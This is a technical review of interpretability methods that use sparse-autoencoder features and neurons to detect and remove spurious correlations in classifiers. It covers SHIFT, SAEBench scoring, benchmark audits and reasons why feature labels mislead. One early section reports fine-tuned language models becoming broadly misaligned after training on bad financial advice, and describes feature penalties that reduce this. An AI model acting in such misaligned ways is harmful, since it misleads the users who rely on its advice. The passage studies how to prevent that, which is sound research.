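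The method used to remove a direction also affects the result. Nadaf cites experiments by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which projecting out a persona direction during fine-tuning reduced misalignment at two model sizes. At a third size, 7 billion parameters, steering away from the direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, while steering by the same amount along a random direction lowered it. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that subtracting a fixed amount pushes the activation below zero, which gives training something to compensate for. They ran each condition only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A developer who saw only the steering experiment might conclude that the direction was mislabeled, when the problem was the removal method.

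### Choosing features without reading them

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) chose SAE features by their effects. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a copy that had become misaligned after training on bad financial advice, and listed the features whose average strength had changed most. They then steered with each feature and kept 20 that caused misalignment when pushed one way in the original model and reduced it when pushed the other way in the misaligned copy.

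During a new round of fine-tuning, they penalised changes in those features instead of ablating them. For a feature that misalignment had strengthened, the penalty was

$$\lambda \,\max\left(0,\; f_i^{\text{new}} - f_i^{\text{original}}\right)^2,$$

averaged over the tokens of the training answers. For a feature that misalignment had weakened, they penalised decreases in the same way. The model could still use each feature as much as it had before.

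| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Misaligned answers | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | – |
| 1,000 | 21% | negligible incoherence |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 12% incoherent answers |

When they froze the layers after the SAE, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with almost no added incoherence. The same 20 features also worked when the training data came from other domains, such as health, law and car advice. Across six domains, an intermediate penalty reduced misalignment by 93% and the model's tendency to give the intended bad advice by only about 4%. So an intervention during training can preserve the narrow behaviour that Nadaf's projection eliminated, though the two experiments used different models and measures.

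Ustaomeroglu and Qu also penalised random features, and features chosen only because fine-tuning had changed them most. These choices reduced misalignment less than the features chosen by causal tests, or not at all, so the causal tests improved the selection. But the experiment tests the repair rather than human judgment, since nobody had to read a label. It also required a misaligned copy of the model and prompts that exposed its misalignment, which a developer may not have.

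Training for longer brought the misalignment back, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu removed it again by replacing the activations at the SAE's layer with those of the original model, so the signal responsible must already have been present at that layer. They searched again and found other features with similar effects, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower. The model seems to have learned to produce the behaviour through features that weren't on the original list. A correct list of harmful features can therefore become incomplete with further training.

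### A matched test of relevance

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) comes closest to testing the relevance judgment itself. It describes fine-tuning ClinicalBERT, a model for medical text, while blocking selected SAE features. One version blocked features related to artifacts (accidental traces in the data), and another blocked the same number of features related to mortality. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, blocking the artifact features improved both measures of predictive performance, while blocking the mortality features worsened both.

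If blocking any set of features helped, for instance by preventing overfitting, both versions should have improved. The opposite results show that it mattered which features the researchers blocked. They matched the number of features but not their influence, so blocking the mortality features might have done more damage partly because those features were more active. But that can't explain why blocking the artifact features improved performance. F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve summarise performance across all the examples, so they don't measure how well the model does on patients for whom the artifacts suggest the wrong answer.

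### Judging neurons in an image classifier

Crowdworkers had already judged the relevance of features in image models on a much larger scale. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) studied ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its features were single neurons from the next-to-last layer of a network, because SAEs were not yet in common use. The network was trained on images altered to mislead it, which makes its neurons easier to visualise.

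For each class, they picked the five neurons that contributed most to the class score on average. Workers saw the five images that activated a neuron most, along with heatmaps and edited images that exaggerated whatever the neuron detected. The workers then said whether the neuron focused on the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of the five workers chose a separate object or the background, the neuron counted as spurious for that class.

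The workers judged 3,840 pairs of class and neuron and found 468 of them, about 12%, spurious. Adding earlier annotations for the remaining classes gave 630 spurious pairs in 357 classes. A neuron for flowers counted as relevant to daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies. Some decisions were close, such as the one on a neuron in the alpine ibex class, where three workers saw a focus on the mountain or background and two saw a focus on the animal.

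A second group of workers checked whether each neuron highlighted the same thing in other images from the top fifth of activations. They agreed that it did in 95.3% of the 5,000 pairs. This is better evidence for a label than the top five images alone, but it doesn't cover the weak activations that the next step relies on.

Wang and colleagues gave each image $x$ a spuriosity score, the average standardised activation of the neurons judged spurious for its class:

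$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Here $S$ is the set of those neurons, $r_i(x)$ is a neuron's activation, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and standard deviation within the class. Otters appear in water in high-scoring pictures and on land in low-scoring ones. The researchers defined the spurious gap as accuracy on the ten highest-scoring test images of each class minus accuracy on the ten lowest-scoring. All 89 classifiers they tested did worse on the low-scoring images, by 10% to 30% on average.

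### Why sorting is weaker than intervening

Unlike an ablation, which changes one component and keeps the photograph the same, sorting compares different photographs. It therefore has the same weakness as comparing biographies of different people. If people tend to photograph otters on land from further away, accuracy will be lower on those pictures even for a classifier that doesn't use water. The workers could then be right that a neuron detects water, and the gap in accuracy could be large, even though the classifier doesn't depend on water.

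The rankings also came from a single network's neurons, and the researchers used them to test all the other networks. Wang and colleagues found that the gaps for different classes were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.69, and concluded that models trained on the same data learn the same biases. That is plausible, but the gaps would probably also be similar if the low-scoring images were simply harder to recognise. A useful comparison would be to sort the images by a neuron that workers had judged relevant. If accuracy fell just as much when that neuron was weak, the original gap would be little evidence that the models rely on spurious cues.

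The gap was negative in 15.7% of the classes, meaning classifiers did worse when the supposedly helpful cue was present. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2% lower on the high-scoring images. Those pictures often show a whole car, and the classifier may answer with a type of car instead. Nearly two thirds of the neurons judged spurious for one class were relevant to another, so such conflicts arise easily. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of high-scoring images contained several objects, compared with 8% of low-scoring ones. Part of the gap therefore comes from ambiguous pictures, and we can't tell from its sign whether a classifier uses the cue.

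Wang and colleagues preferred sorting because the earlier method, adding noise to the relevant part of the image, produces unnatural pictures and penalises models that are sensitive to noise. They also tried gentler edits, such as greying, blurring or scrambling the regions that a neuron highlighted. When they blurred a keyboard and desk, one classifier that had wrongly predicted "desktop computer" gave the correct label. Because blurring changes the input, it gives better evidence that the classifier used the region, although it can remove more than the suspected cue.

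They also tried a repair, retraining only the last layer on the 100 lowest-scoring training images from each affected class. The average gap fell below 5%, while overall accuracy dropped by 1% to 3%. Retraining on 100 random images per class didn't close the gap, so the ranking mattered. However, they stopped training once the gap fell below 5%, and they measured success with the same kind of score they had used to select the images. The repair made accuracy more even along the ranking, but it doesn't show that the workers had identified the cause of the original difference.

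### Ablating SAE features in vision models

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, intervened on features and measured worst-group accuracy. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, can classify an image by finding the description that fits it best. Their sparse autoencoders had 49,152 features per layer.

They tested Waterbirds, which has misleading backgrounds, and a version of CelebA that reverses the earlier roles, with gender as the target and blond hair as the spurious signal. In each layer, they set to zero every feature whose average strength was at least a threshold $\tau$ higher on images with the spurious attribute than on images without it. They chose $\tau$ on validation data under two rules. The strict rule looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy, while the relaxed rule let accuracy in the other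 groups fall by up to 4%.

The table gives the best worst-group accuracy on test images from any layer.

| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 77.8% | 22.4% |
| Selected SAE features, strict rule | 81.1% | 24.6% |
| Selected SAE features, relaxed rule | 86.7% | 36.6% |
| Random SAE features, relaxed rule | 78.9% | 22.6% |
| Selected neurons, relaxed rule | 80.6% | 22.4% |

The strict results are small. All the worst-group figures for CelebA are multiples of 1/180, so the group apparently contains 180 pictures, and the gain of 3.3 points comes from six of them. Joseph and colleagues also report the best of many combinations of layer and SAE, which favours lucky results. The relaxed gains, about 9 and 14 points, are harder to attribute to chance. The random control supports them only weakly, because most random features are inactive here too.

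The researchers used attribute annotations to select the features and only afterwards looked at the images that activated them most, which showed blond hair and land or water backgrounds. The experiment therefore confirms that ablating features for a known spurious signal can help the worst group, but it doesn't test whether a person could have picked out the features from their labels. The same is true of their defence against images with misleading words written on them. Ablating 495 features for that defence raised accuracy from 54% to 79% on one test set and by 4 to 6 points on two others, and lowered it by 0.7 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

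Another way of breaking up CLIP's representation gave a larger improvement on Waterbirds. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits the network's final output into 50 concepts and rebuilds it without the background concepts, which improved worst-group accuracy by 22.6%. The comparison includes a version rebuilt from all 50 concepts, so the effect of removing backgrounds can be separated from that of rebuilding the output. Showing that the improvement depends on which concepts are removed would also require a test that removes the same number of other concepts.

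Removing a spurious feature's influence completely may be too much, even when the right feature has been identified. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) reduced image classifiers' reliance on spurious features by adjustable amounts. On Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, another image dataset, worst-group accuracy rose at first and then fell, because a different group that still relied on the feature became the worst. The developer can't locate that turning point from a reader's judgment that the feature is spurious. Locating it requires the accuracy for each group, and therefore the group labels that judging features by their descriptions was supposed to make unnecessary.

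## Can a language model or an effect score replace the human judge?

SHIFT requires a person to read dozens of features for every classifier. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to repeat it on many SAEs to find out which kinds separate concepts best, so they automated the choice of features. In one version, a language model reads and judges the features. In the other, a probe trained to predict gender ranks the features, and no one reads them.

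### A language model as the judge

The version with a language model begins much like SHIFT. Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on the ambiguous set and select the features with the largest absolute attribution scores for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then gives each feature ratings from 0 to 4, and they ablate the features it rates as unrelated to the intended signal. A person has to name the intended signal, such as profession, but doesn't have to know that gender is the problem.

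The prompt marks the tokens that activate the feature and gives its strength at each one. The model summarises the texts in one sentence and the promoted tokens in another, briefly explains its decision and then gives its ratings. A 4 means that most of the evidence clearly relates to the concept. A 1 means that no example relates to it directly, though single tokens may have a distant connection. In one of the prompt's worked examples, a feature active on words about radio and television stations gets a 4 for "filmmaker", which many people would find generous.

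Karvonen and colleagues also rated 60 examples by hand and compared their ratings with the model's. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of examples on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of ratings but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, and the researchers considered anything above 0.4 reasonable.

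If each rating is a yes or no and both raters call 30% of features gender-related, they would agree on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of features by chance, and a kappa of 0.44 would correspond to agreement on 76%. At that rate, the model's ratings would have differed from a person's on about 16 of the 67 Pythia features in the original SHIFT experiment, in which the researchers kept only 12 features.

The estimate is also imprecise. With 60 examples and the same assumptions, the 95% interval around 0.44 runs from about 0.2 to 0.7, so the two kappas don't show that gender is harder to judge than profession. Karvonen and colleagues had also revised the prompt after looking at examples where the ratings differed. If they measured agreement on those same examples, it would probably be lower on new ones. And they don't report how often two people would agree with each other, so some of the disagreement may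 come from features that are simply hard to judge. (Newer models may do better, but someone would have to measure their agreement again.)

When the model erred, it tended to give a 0 to features that did relate to the concept. If it gives a nursing feature a 0 for profession, the program ablates that feature and the classifier loses part of the intended signal. The prompt also has the model label a feature as unrelated to every concept if it can't find a coherent description. The program would therefore ablate an influential feature that nobody can interpret. Marks and colleagues, by contrast, left such features alone on Gemma.

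Karvonen and colleagues also used the language model to filter features that a probe had already selected for ablation. Here a mistaken 0 has the opposite effect, leaving a real gender feature in the classifier. To reduce such misses, they accepted any feature rated 1 or higher.

### Ranking features with a gender probe

The version without a judge uses a separate probe trained to predict gender. The program ranks the SAE's features by the size of their attribution scores for this probe, then ablates the top 10 or 20, say, from the nurse classifier.

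This method needs gender labels, so someone must already have identified gender as the spurious property and recorded it for many biographies. The gender probe can't be trained on the ambiguous set, because it would then be the same as the nurse classifier. Its training data must include male nurses or female professors, the examples SHIFT was designed to do without. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their method corresponds to the feature skyline of Marks and colleagues.

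The gender probe may also give a high rank to a feature that the nurse classifier doesn't use, such as one for women's sports. Ablating that feature would do little harm, but the feature would take up one of the limited places on the list.

The automated methods can work well on the biographies. On Pythia-70M, the best SAE raised accuracy for profession from 72% to 91% on nurses and professors, and lowered accuracy for gender from 77% to 52%. For architects and journalists, accuracy for profession rose from 63% to 88%. These figures are the best from a range of SAEs, so a developer with only one SAE should expect worse results.

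Adding the language model as a filter made little difference to how the SAEs compared. Scores with and without the filter correlated at 0.81 across SAEs on the spurious-correlation task, and at 0.88 on a related test of whether an SAE separates similar concepts. These correlations compare scores for whole SAEs, so they don't measure whether the judge was right about individual features. A judge that approved every feature would produce a correlation of 1. The model judged most of the probe-selected features interpretable, so the filter often had little to remove.

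The filter was useful for catching an untrained SAE. Without a judge, this SAE, which had random weights, did fairly well on the test of related concepts. It had about 9,000 active features per token, far more than the 2,304 numbers in the activation vector, and Karvonen and colleagues think this density explains the result. Ablating such features can change a probe's predictions even though the features mean nothing to a reader.

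### Turning the result into a score

Karvonen and colleagues measure how well an SAE allows the removal of a spurious signal with a score called spurious correlation removal:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

All three accuracies are for predicting the intended property on the balanced set. $A_{\text{base}}$ is the original classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{ablated}}$ is its accuracy after the ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the spurious correlation. A score of 0 means the ablation did not improve accuracy, and a score of 1 means it raised accuracy to $A_{\text{oracle}}$.

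The human-judged SHIFT experiment supplies real numbers for an example. On Pythia, the original classifier was right 61.9% of the time, SHIFT without retraining reached 88.5%, and the oracle reached 93.0%. The score is therefore

$$\frac{88.5 - 61.9}{93.0 - 61.9} = \frac{26.6}{31.1} = 0.86.$$

On Gemma the score is only (76.0 − 67.7) / (95.0 − 67.7) = 0.30, even though the classifier's answers hardly depended on gender by then. Retraining the head would raise the score to 1.00. So without retraining, the spurious correlation removal score can be low even when little of the spurious signal is left.

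Karvonen and colleagues define the score for the original classifier with features ablated, whereas *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes retraining the classifier on the biased data afterwards. Scores from the two procedures shouldn't be compared.

*SAEBench* averages the score over four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, such as books against CDs and vinyl. In the Amazon task, the classifier has to identify the product category, and the review's sentiment replaces gender as the spurious signal. This is a useful addition because deleting a few pronouns was enough to solve the nurse and professor task, while people praise and criticise products in many more ways than a short word list could cover. But neither *SAEBench* nor the earlier paper compares the SAEs with word deletion on the Amazon task, so it's unclear how much harder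 it is. Karvonen and colleagues left Pythia-70M out of the Amazon tests because probes on that model identified product categories poorly.

**Targeted probe perturbation** doesn't require a spurious correlation. It tests whether an SAE keeps related concepts, such as different professions, in separate features. The researchers train one probe per profession, ablate the features that contribute most to one of them, and measure how much the accuracy of every probe falls. If $D_{ij}$ is the drop for profession $j$ after ablating the features for profession $i$, the score is

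$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i}\, D_{ii} - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\, D_{ij}.$$

If ablating the attorney features lowers the attorney probe's accuracy by 20 points and that of the other probes by 3 points on average, attorneys contribute 0.17. A low score can mean that the ablated features hardly affected their own probe or that they affected all the probes alike. (The formula uses drops in accuracy. Both papers print it with changes in accuracy instead, which would make good scores negative.)

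### Why *SAEBench* dropped the judge

*SAEBench* selects features using only the gender or sentiment probe, citing the cost and possible biases of a language-model judge. It reports that people and a language model had checked the probe-selected features and found them interpretable and closely related to the intended concepts, but it gives no agreement figures for that check.

This was a sensible choice for comparing more than 200 SAEs, because the test takes about six minutes per SAE after 22 minutes of preparation. The researchers had also created the spurious correlations themselves, so they already knew what to remove and had the labels. But a developer inspecting an unfamiliar classifier doesn't have these advantages. For example, they can't use a probe for gender to discover that the classifier also relies on the length of a biography.

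### The scores under audit

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six of the measures in *SAEBench*, a suite Chanin helped build. It recommends that researchers stop using spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation to evaluate SAEs.

It tested whether the scores stayed the same across repeated runs, rose as an SAE trained, and agreed with a known standard of quality. In the table, SCR is spurious correlation removal and TPP is targeted probe perturbation. The repeated runs used one SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the training results come from four other SAEs on the same model, and the correlations come from 35 SAEs trained on artificial data.

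| | 10 features ablated | 100 features | 500 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, mean of five runs (standard deviation) | 0.174 (0.008) | 0.364 (0.016) | 0.351 (0.022) |
| SCR during training | fell for 2 of 4 SAEs | fell for all 4 | fell for all 4 |
| SCR, correlation with true quality | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, mean of five runs (standard deviation) | 0.025 (0.010) | 0.157 (0.022) | 0.345 (0.010) |
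| TPP during training | rose for all 4 | fell for all 4 | fell for all 4 |
| TPP, correlation with true quality | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |

If a researcher tests two SAEs once each, ablating ten features, their SCR scores have to differ by about 0.031 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The same formula gives a threshold of about 0.039 for TPP, which is larger than the TPP score itself, so TPP with ten features is almost useless for comparing two SAEs on one run each.

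Chanin also trained four similar SAE designs three times each. With ten features ablated, a different design had the best SCR score in each of the three rounds. Chance could easily produce this result, which is a problem for anyone using SCR to find the better design. Only 9% of the variation in the score came from the design, and the rest came from differences between training runs and between checkpoints.

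Chanin argues that a measure of quality should rise as an SAE trains. With ten features ablated, SCR fell for two of the SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens of training. Chanin's conclusion that an untrained SAE is therefore better than a trained one goes too far, because the calculation leaves out the first 100 million tokens, and in a separate test an SAE with random weights scored −0.002, compared with 0.208 for a properly trained one.

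Karvonen and colleagues found that SCR increased during training and reached, on average, 85% of its final value after the first 20 million tokens. They trained their SAEs on 200 million tokens, whereas Chanin used 1.5 billion. Perhaps the score rises quickly and then slowly declines. Longer training might divide gender among more specialised features, so that the top ten cover less of it. That would be a real change in the SAE, but not necessarily a loss of quality. This explains the decline with 500 features ablated less convincingly, and Chanin did not test it.

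**Agreement with known features.** Nobody has a list of the true features inside a language model, so Chanin used artificial activations made from 16,384 known directions. The 35 trained SAEs had 4,096 features each. Chanin matched their directions to the true ones, and the "true quality" in the table measures how closely they agreed.

SCR tracked this quality fairly well with ten features ablated, but with 50 or more, the better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Even with ten ablated, a perfect dictionary made from the true directions scored lower than 11 of the trained SAEs. TPP had the additional problem of often tracking quality better on properties the SAEs were too small to be expected to learn than on those they should have learned.

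The audit doesn't test why SCR becomes negatively correlated with quality. One likely cause is that the ablation removes far too many features. Each spurious property in the artificial data was one true feature or a combination of two, so ablating 500 features removes hundreds of unrelated ones. This could give a better SAE a lower score. A good SAE may have the intended signal in a single feature, so an ablation that happens to include that feature removes the signal completely, while a poor SAE may spread the signal over many features, some of which survive.

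Results on Gemma-2-2B fit this explanation. With an SAE of about 16,000 features, SCR rose from 0.287 with ten features ablated to 0.410 with 50, then fell to 0.302 with 500. But excessive ablation less obviously explains the perfect dictionary's poor result with only ten features ablated.

*SAEBench* had already reported that its comparisons between kinds of SAE were consistent from 5 to 50 ablated features but not at 500, and it used 20 for its main results. The correlation of −0.64 therefore comes from a setting that *SAEBench* treated as unsuitable. However, the correlation was already −0.31 at 50 features, which is within the range *SAEBench* considered consistent.

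Chanin also varied the settings of the ten-feature test. On the artificial data, the correlation between SCR and true quality was 0.79 when the classifier trained on batches of 16 examples and 0.54 with batches of 64. When the true features varied more in strength, the correlation among trained SAEs was +0.90, and when they were active more often, it was −0.10. Chanin considers this range a serious failure, but each of these variations had only five trained SAEs. With five items, a rank correlation has a standard deviation of 0.5 even when the two rankings are unrelated. The negative correlations with many features ablated are stronger evidence because they come from all 35 SAEs.

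Researchers have continued to use the score. In August 2026, *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* presented a higher SCR as indicating a better SAE.

### Comparing SAEs and checking one feature

These problems mostly affect comparisons between SAEs. A developer who wants to know whether the "née" feature influences a nurse classifier can run the same classifier on the same biographies with and without the feature. This doesn't involve retraining the classifier, so it avoids most of the noise that Chanin measured. It also doesn't matter whether another SAE would score higher. The main source of uncertainty is the choice of biographies.

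SCR can also be low even when a person has judged every ablated feature correctly. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, joined eight SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When they ablated the 20 features most related to gender, the joined SAE scored 0.021 on professors and nurses, compared with 0.047 for a single SAE with the same total number of features. They suggest that the joined SAE contained more than 20 similar gender features, so ablating 20 left others in place.

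In Gadgil and colleagues' other method, each SAE trains on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct, which discourages duplicates. This method scored 0.066, compared with 0.047 for the single large SAE. They report intervals of about ±0.015 for both scores, so the advantage is uncertain.

Some lessons from the benchmarks apply to checking particular features. If accuracy falls when a developer ablates a long list of features, some of those features may have carried the intended signal, even if the list also contains many real gender features. Ablating smaller sets can help the developer find which removals lower accuracy.

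The classifier's training settings can also change the result. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier on Gemma-2-2B with large batches, its accuracy for gender was below 55%, so it hardly used gender. With smaller batches, the classifier used gender and profession more evenly. High learning rates made the strength and direction of its preference between the two vary. Classifiers trained on the same biographies can therefore depend on the same feature to different degrees, so a developer who retrains the classifier has to repeat the ablation.

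In another experiment from the audit, Chanin took a working SAE and shuffled the directions among its features. Each feature was still active on the same texts but now contributed a different direction to the activations. *SAEBench* has a test in which one language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. The score on this test was 0.790 both before and after the shuffle, while SCR fell from 0.208 to −0.002. A description can therefore predict well when a feature is active even though ablating the feature doesn't have the effect the description suggests. The judge that Karvonen and colleagues used might have detected the mismatch, because it was also given the tokens each feature promotes, which depend on the feature's direction.

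## Why do a feature's label and its measured effect disagree?

Suppose a reader labels a feature "maiden names", but ablating it barely changes the nurse classifier's predictions, or changes them for biographies that contain no maiden name. If someone ran the ablation instead of estimating its effect from gradients, estimation error can't explain the disagreement. Either the label misdescribes what the feature does in this classifier, or the ablation failed to isolate the feature's contribution. Each problem has several possible causes, which an extra measurement can usually distinguish.

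### What activates a feature and what the feature does

An SAE's encoder computes each feature's strength from the activation vector, and its decoder holds the directions $v_i$ that those strengths multiply. People write most labels by looking at texts where a feature is strong, which are evidence about the encoder. The effect of ablating the feature depends on its decoder direction and on what the rest of the network does with that direction. Training doesn't require the words that activate a feature to resemble the words it makes more likely.

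*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reports an input score and an output score for 100 random features in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Both scores use a list of the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much more likely a listed token becomes when the researchers strengthen the feature after the words "In my experience,".

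One feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. When the researchers greatly strengthened it, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81, but its input score is zero. In general, input scores were high in early layers, output scores were high in late layers, and few features scored high on both.

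A feature with a low output score can still have an effect. The score shows only that the tokens the feature promotes are a poor guide to that effect. The "primary" feature, for example, seems to carry information about the previous word to later layers, and a classifier could use that information. The SHIFT researchers could see the promoted tokens when they judged features, which would have helped them most with late layers.

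Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, studied how often what activates a feature differs in meaning from what the feature promotes when strengthened. They had a language model describe each separately. To test the first description, the model wrote texts that should activate the feature and similar texts that shouldn't, and at least 80% of each group had to behave as predicted. Both descriptions passed their tests for 215 of 250 features from Gemma-2-2B.

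| Relation between the two descriptions | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Active on construction materials, promotes "mortar" and "limestone" |
| Different but related concepts | 63.7% | Active on tourism, promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | Active on "progress", promotes British forms such as "whilst" |

The input and output sides therefore differ for 70.7% of the features with reliable descriptions. This figure overstates the problem for judging relevance, because many of the related pairs would get the same verdict. Someone who considers tourism irrelevant to a task will usually think the same of Malibu. Other pairs are more worrying. For example, one feature is active on "alone" and promotes "horrible" and "disgusting", so a person who judged it by its input would miss its negative tone.

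A feature's effect can also vary from one text to the next. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded the change $\Delta_j$ in the model's scores for every word in its vocabulary. They summarised the agreement among $n$ contexts as

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}\cos(\Delta_j,\Delta_k),$$

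which is 1 if the removal always pushes the scores in the same direction and near 0 if the changes have little in common.

Few features had consistent effects. Across three SAEs, 10,632 features involved in recalling a city's country had enough data to analyse, and only 25 of them had effects along a single direction. Of 239 features associated with tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, only three did. This makes sense for copying, since a feature that helps the model copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to affect different words.

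The test is very demanding because it compares changes across the whole vocabulary. The nurse classifier has only one score. If its head takes input from the same layer as the SAE, zeroing a given feature always moves that score in the same direction. The original SHIFT experiment also removed features from earlier layers, and the effects of those features could vary between biographies.

A simple way to detect a mismatch is to rank the biographies by how much the ablation changes their scores, then describe the top ones without looking at the feature's label. If ablating the "maiden names" feature mostly changes the scores of people with two surnames, regardless of gender, the reader has misjudged the feature's role.

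### A label written from other texts

A feature's label can be accurate for general web text and still be wrong for biographies. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports an early example with a neuron in the last layer of BERT. The sentences that activated this neuron most suggested a different concept in each of three datasets, one of which was a collection of books.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) suggests that this illusion also arose because the researchers looked only at the highest activations. This matters for ablation because many weak activations can add up to more than a few strong ones. Suppose a feature has a strength of 5 on 100 tokens of "née" and a strength of 1 on 900 tokens of "formerly". The top excerpts would all show "née", but "formerly" supplies 900 of the 1,400 units of strength, or 64%. Zeroing the feature would then mostly remove information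 about people's previous jobs.

Published labels can fail even simpler tests. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label didn't activate the feature at all, because it responds to the programming language Dart. Another feature had the label "third-person singular verbs" but responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

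A researcher can also check whether the label is accurate on the task's data by running the *SAEBench* test on biographies, including some where the feature is weak or inactive. This test uses a feature's description to predict where the feature will be active.

When a label fails this test, the problem may come from the SAE instead of the labeller. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps people tell which. A better label solves the problem if the texts that activate the feature share a grammatical pattern or a topic that the label leaves out, but no label will be accurate if those texts have nothing in common.

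### Concepts that don't match features one to one

A feature may combine two concepts, like the earlier one that was active on both "RN" and women's first names. Ablating it removes part of the intended signal along with part of the spurious one. The ablation's effect on accuracy depends on which signal is more common in the biographies. To measure the two parts separately, an experimenter can ablate the feature only at tokens of one kind, such as first names, and then only at the others.

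The opposite problem, called splitting, occurs when an SAE spreads one concept over several features. This can be harmless if the parts are meaningful, such as one feature for mothers and another for daughters. Kim and colleagues warn about arbitrary splits, such as two features that are active on different mathematical terms for no discernible reason. Each feature looks coherent by itself, so someone has to compare the two to notice the problem.

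*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes how an SAE can split a concept among several features, each of which responds to it only in a certain context. For example, an SAE might have one feature for colour in texts with gendered language and others for colour elsewhere. In standard SAEs, 26.1% of the ten most dominant features belonged to redundant pairs. The encoders in these pairs were less alike than in redundant pairs of less dominant features. Two redundant features may therefore be active on different texts and receive different labels, so a reader may remove only one.

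**Absorption** is a kind of splitting that leaves unexpected gaps in a feature. Let $g$ and $m$ be perpendicular unit vectors, with $g$ the direction for "woman" and $m$ the direction for "midwife". Suppose that every text about a midwife in the SAE's training data is also about a woman, so its activation vector is $g + m$. To reconstruct this vector, an SAE with one feature for each direction needs both features at strength 1, for a total of 2.

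But the midwife feature can take over a share $\delta$ of the "woman" direction, so that it points along $m + \delta g$. The "woman" feature then needs a strength of only $1-\delta$ on midwives. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the total strength is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls from 2 when $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 when $\delta = 1$. Training penalises strength, so it favours absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that this happens in general when one concept always occurs together with a broader one.

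At $\delta = 1$, the "woman" feature is inactive on midwives, so ablating it has no effect on their biographies, even though its label is still broadly right. A reader would probably judge the midwife feature relevant and keep it, without knowing that it also carries gender. Ablating it would remove both gender and profession.

One can detect absorption by finding biographies of women on which the "woman" feature is inactive and checking which features are active instead. It also helps to train a gender probe on balanced data and look for features whose directions are close to the probe's. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that features close to a probe's direction tended to be about equally effective for steering, and that choosing features by activation statistics alone did not find the best ones.

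### Which value replaces the feature?

What an ablation measures depends on the replacement value. Researchers often set a component to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for many components. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines several alternatives. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a dataset, resample ablation uses its value on another, randomly chosen input, and optimal ablation uses the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

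The invented "née" feature from earlier shows how much this matters. Its overlap with the head's weights is 0.6. Its average strength is 1.5 on nurses and 0.1 on professors, so it averages 0.8 on an ambiguous set with equal numbers of each. The table gives the change in the classifier's score for a woman on whom the feature has a strength of 2.0 and a man on whom it has a strength of 0.

| Replacement strength | Woman | Man |
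|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1.20 | 0 |
| Average, 0.8 | −0.72 | +0.48 |
| From a typical nurse, 1.5 | −0.30 | +0.90 |
| From a typical professor, 0.1 | −1.14 | +0.06 |

Zeroing the feature shows what would happen if it were never active, while replacing it with its average shows what would happen if it no longer distinguished one biography from another. In this linear case, the two results always differ by 0.48, so both methods remove the same information about gender but put the classifier's cut-off in different places. Zeroing many features can therefore make a classifier predict "professor" too often, as may have happened to the Gemma classifier before retraining. Replacing them with their averages would keep the mean score the same.

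Resampling keeps the feature's natural variation but gives each biography a strength taken from another. It shows whether the classifier relies on the feature matching the person described. Taking the strength from a version of the same biography with the gender changed is more specific, because it measures how much of gender's effect passes through the feature.

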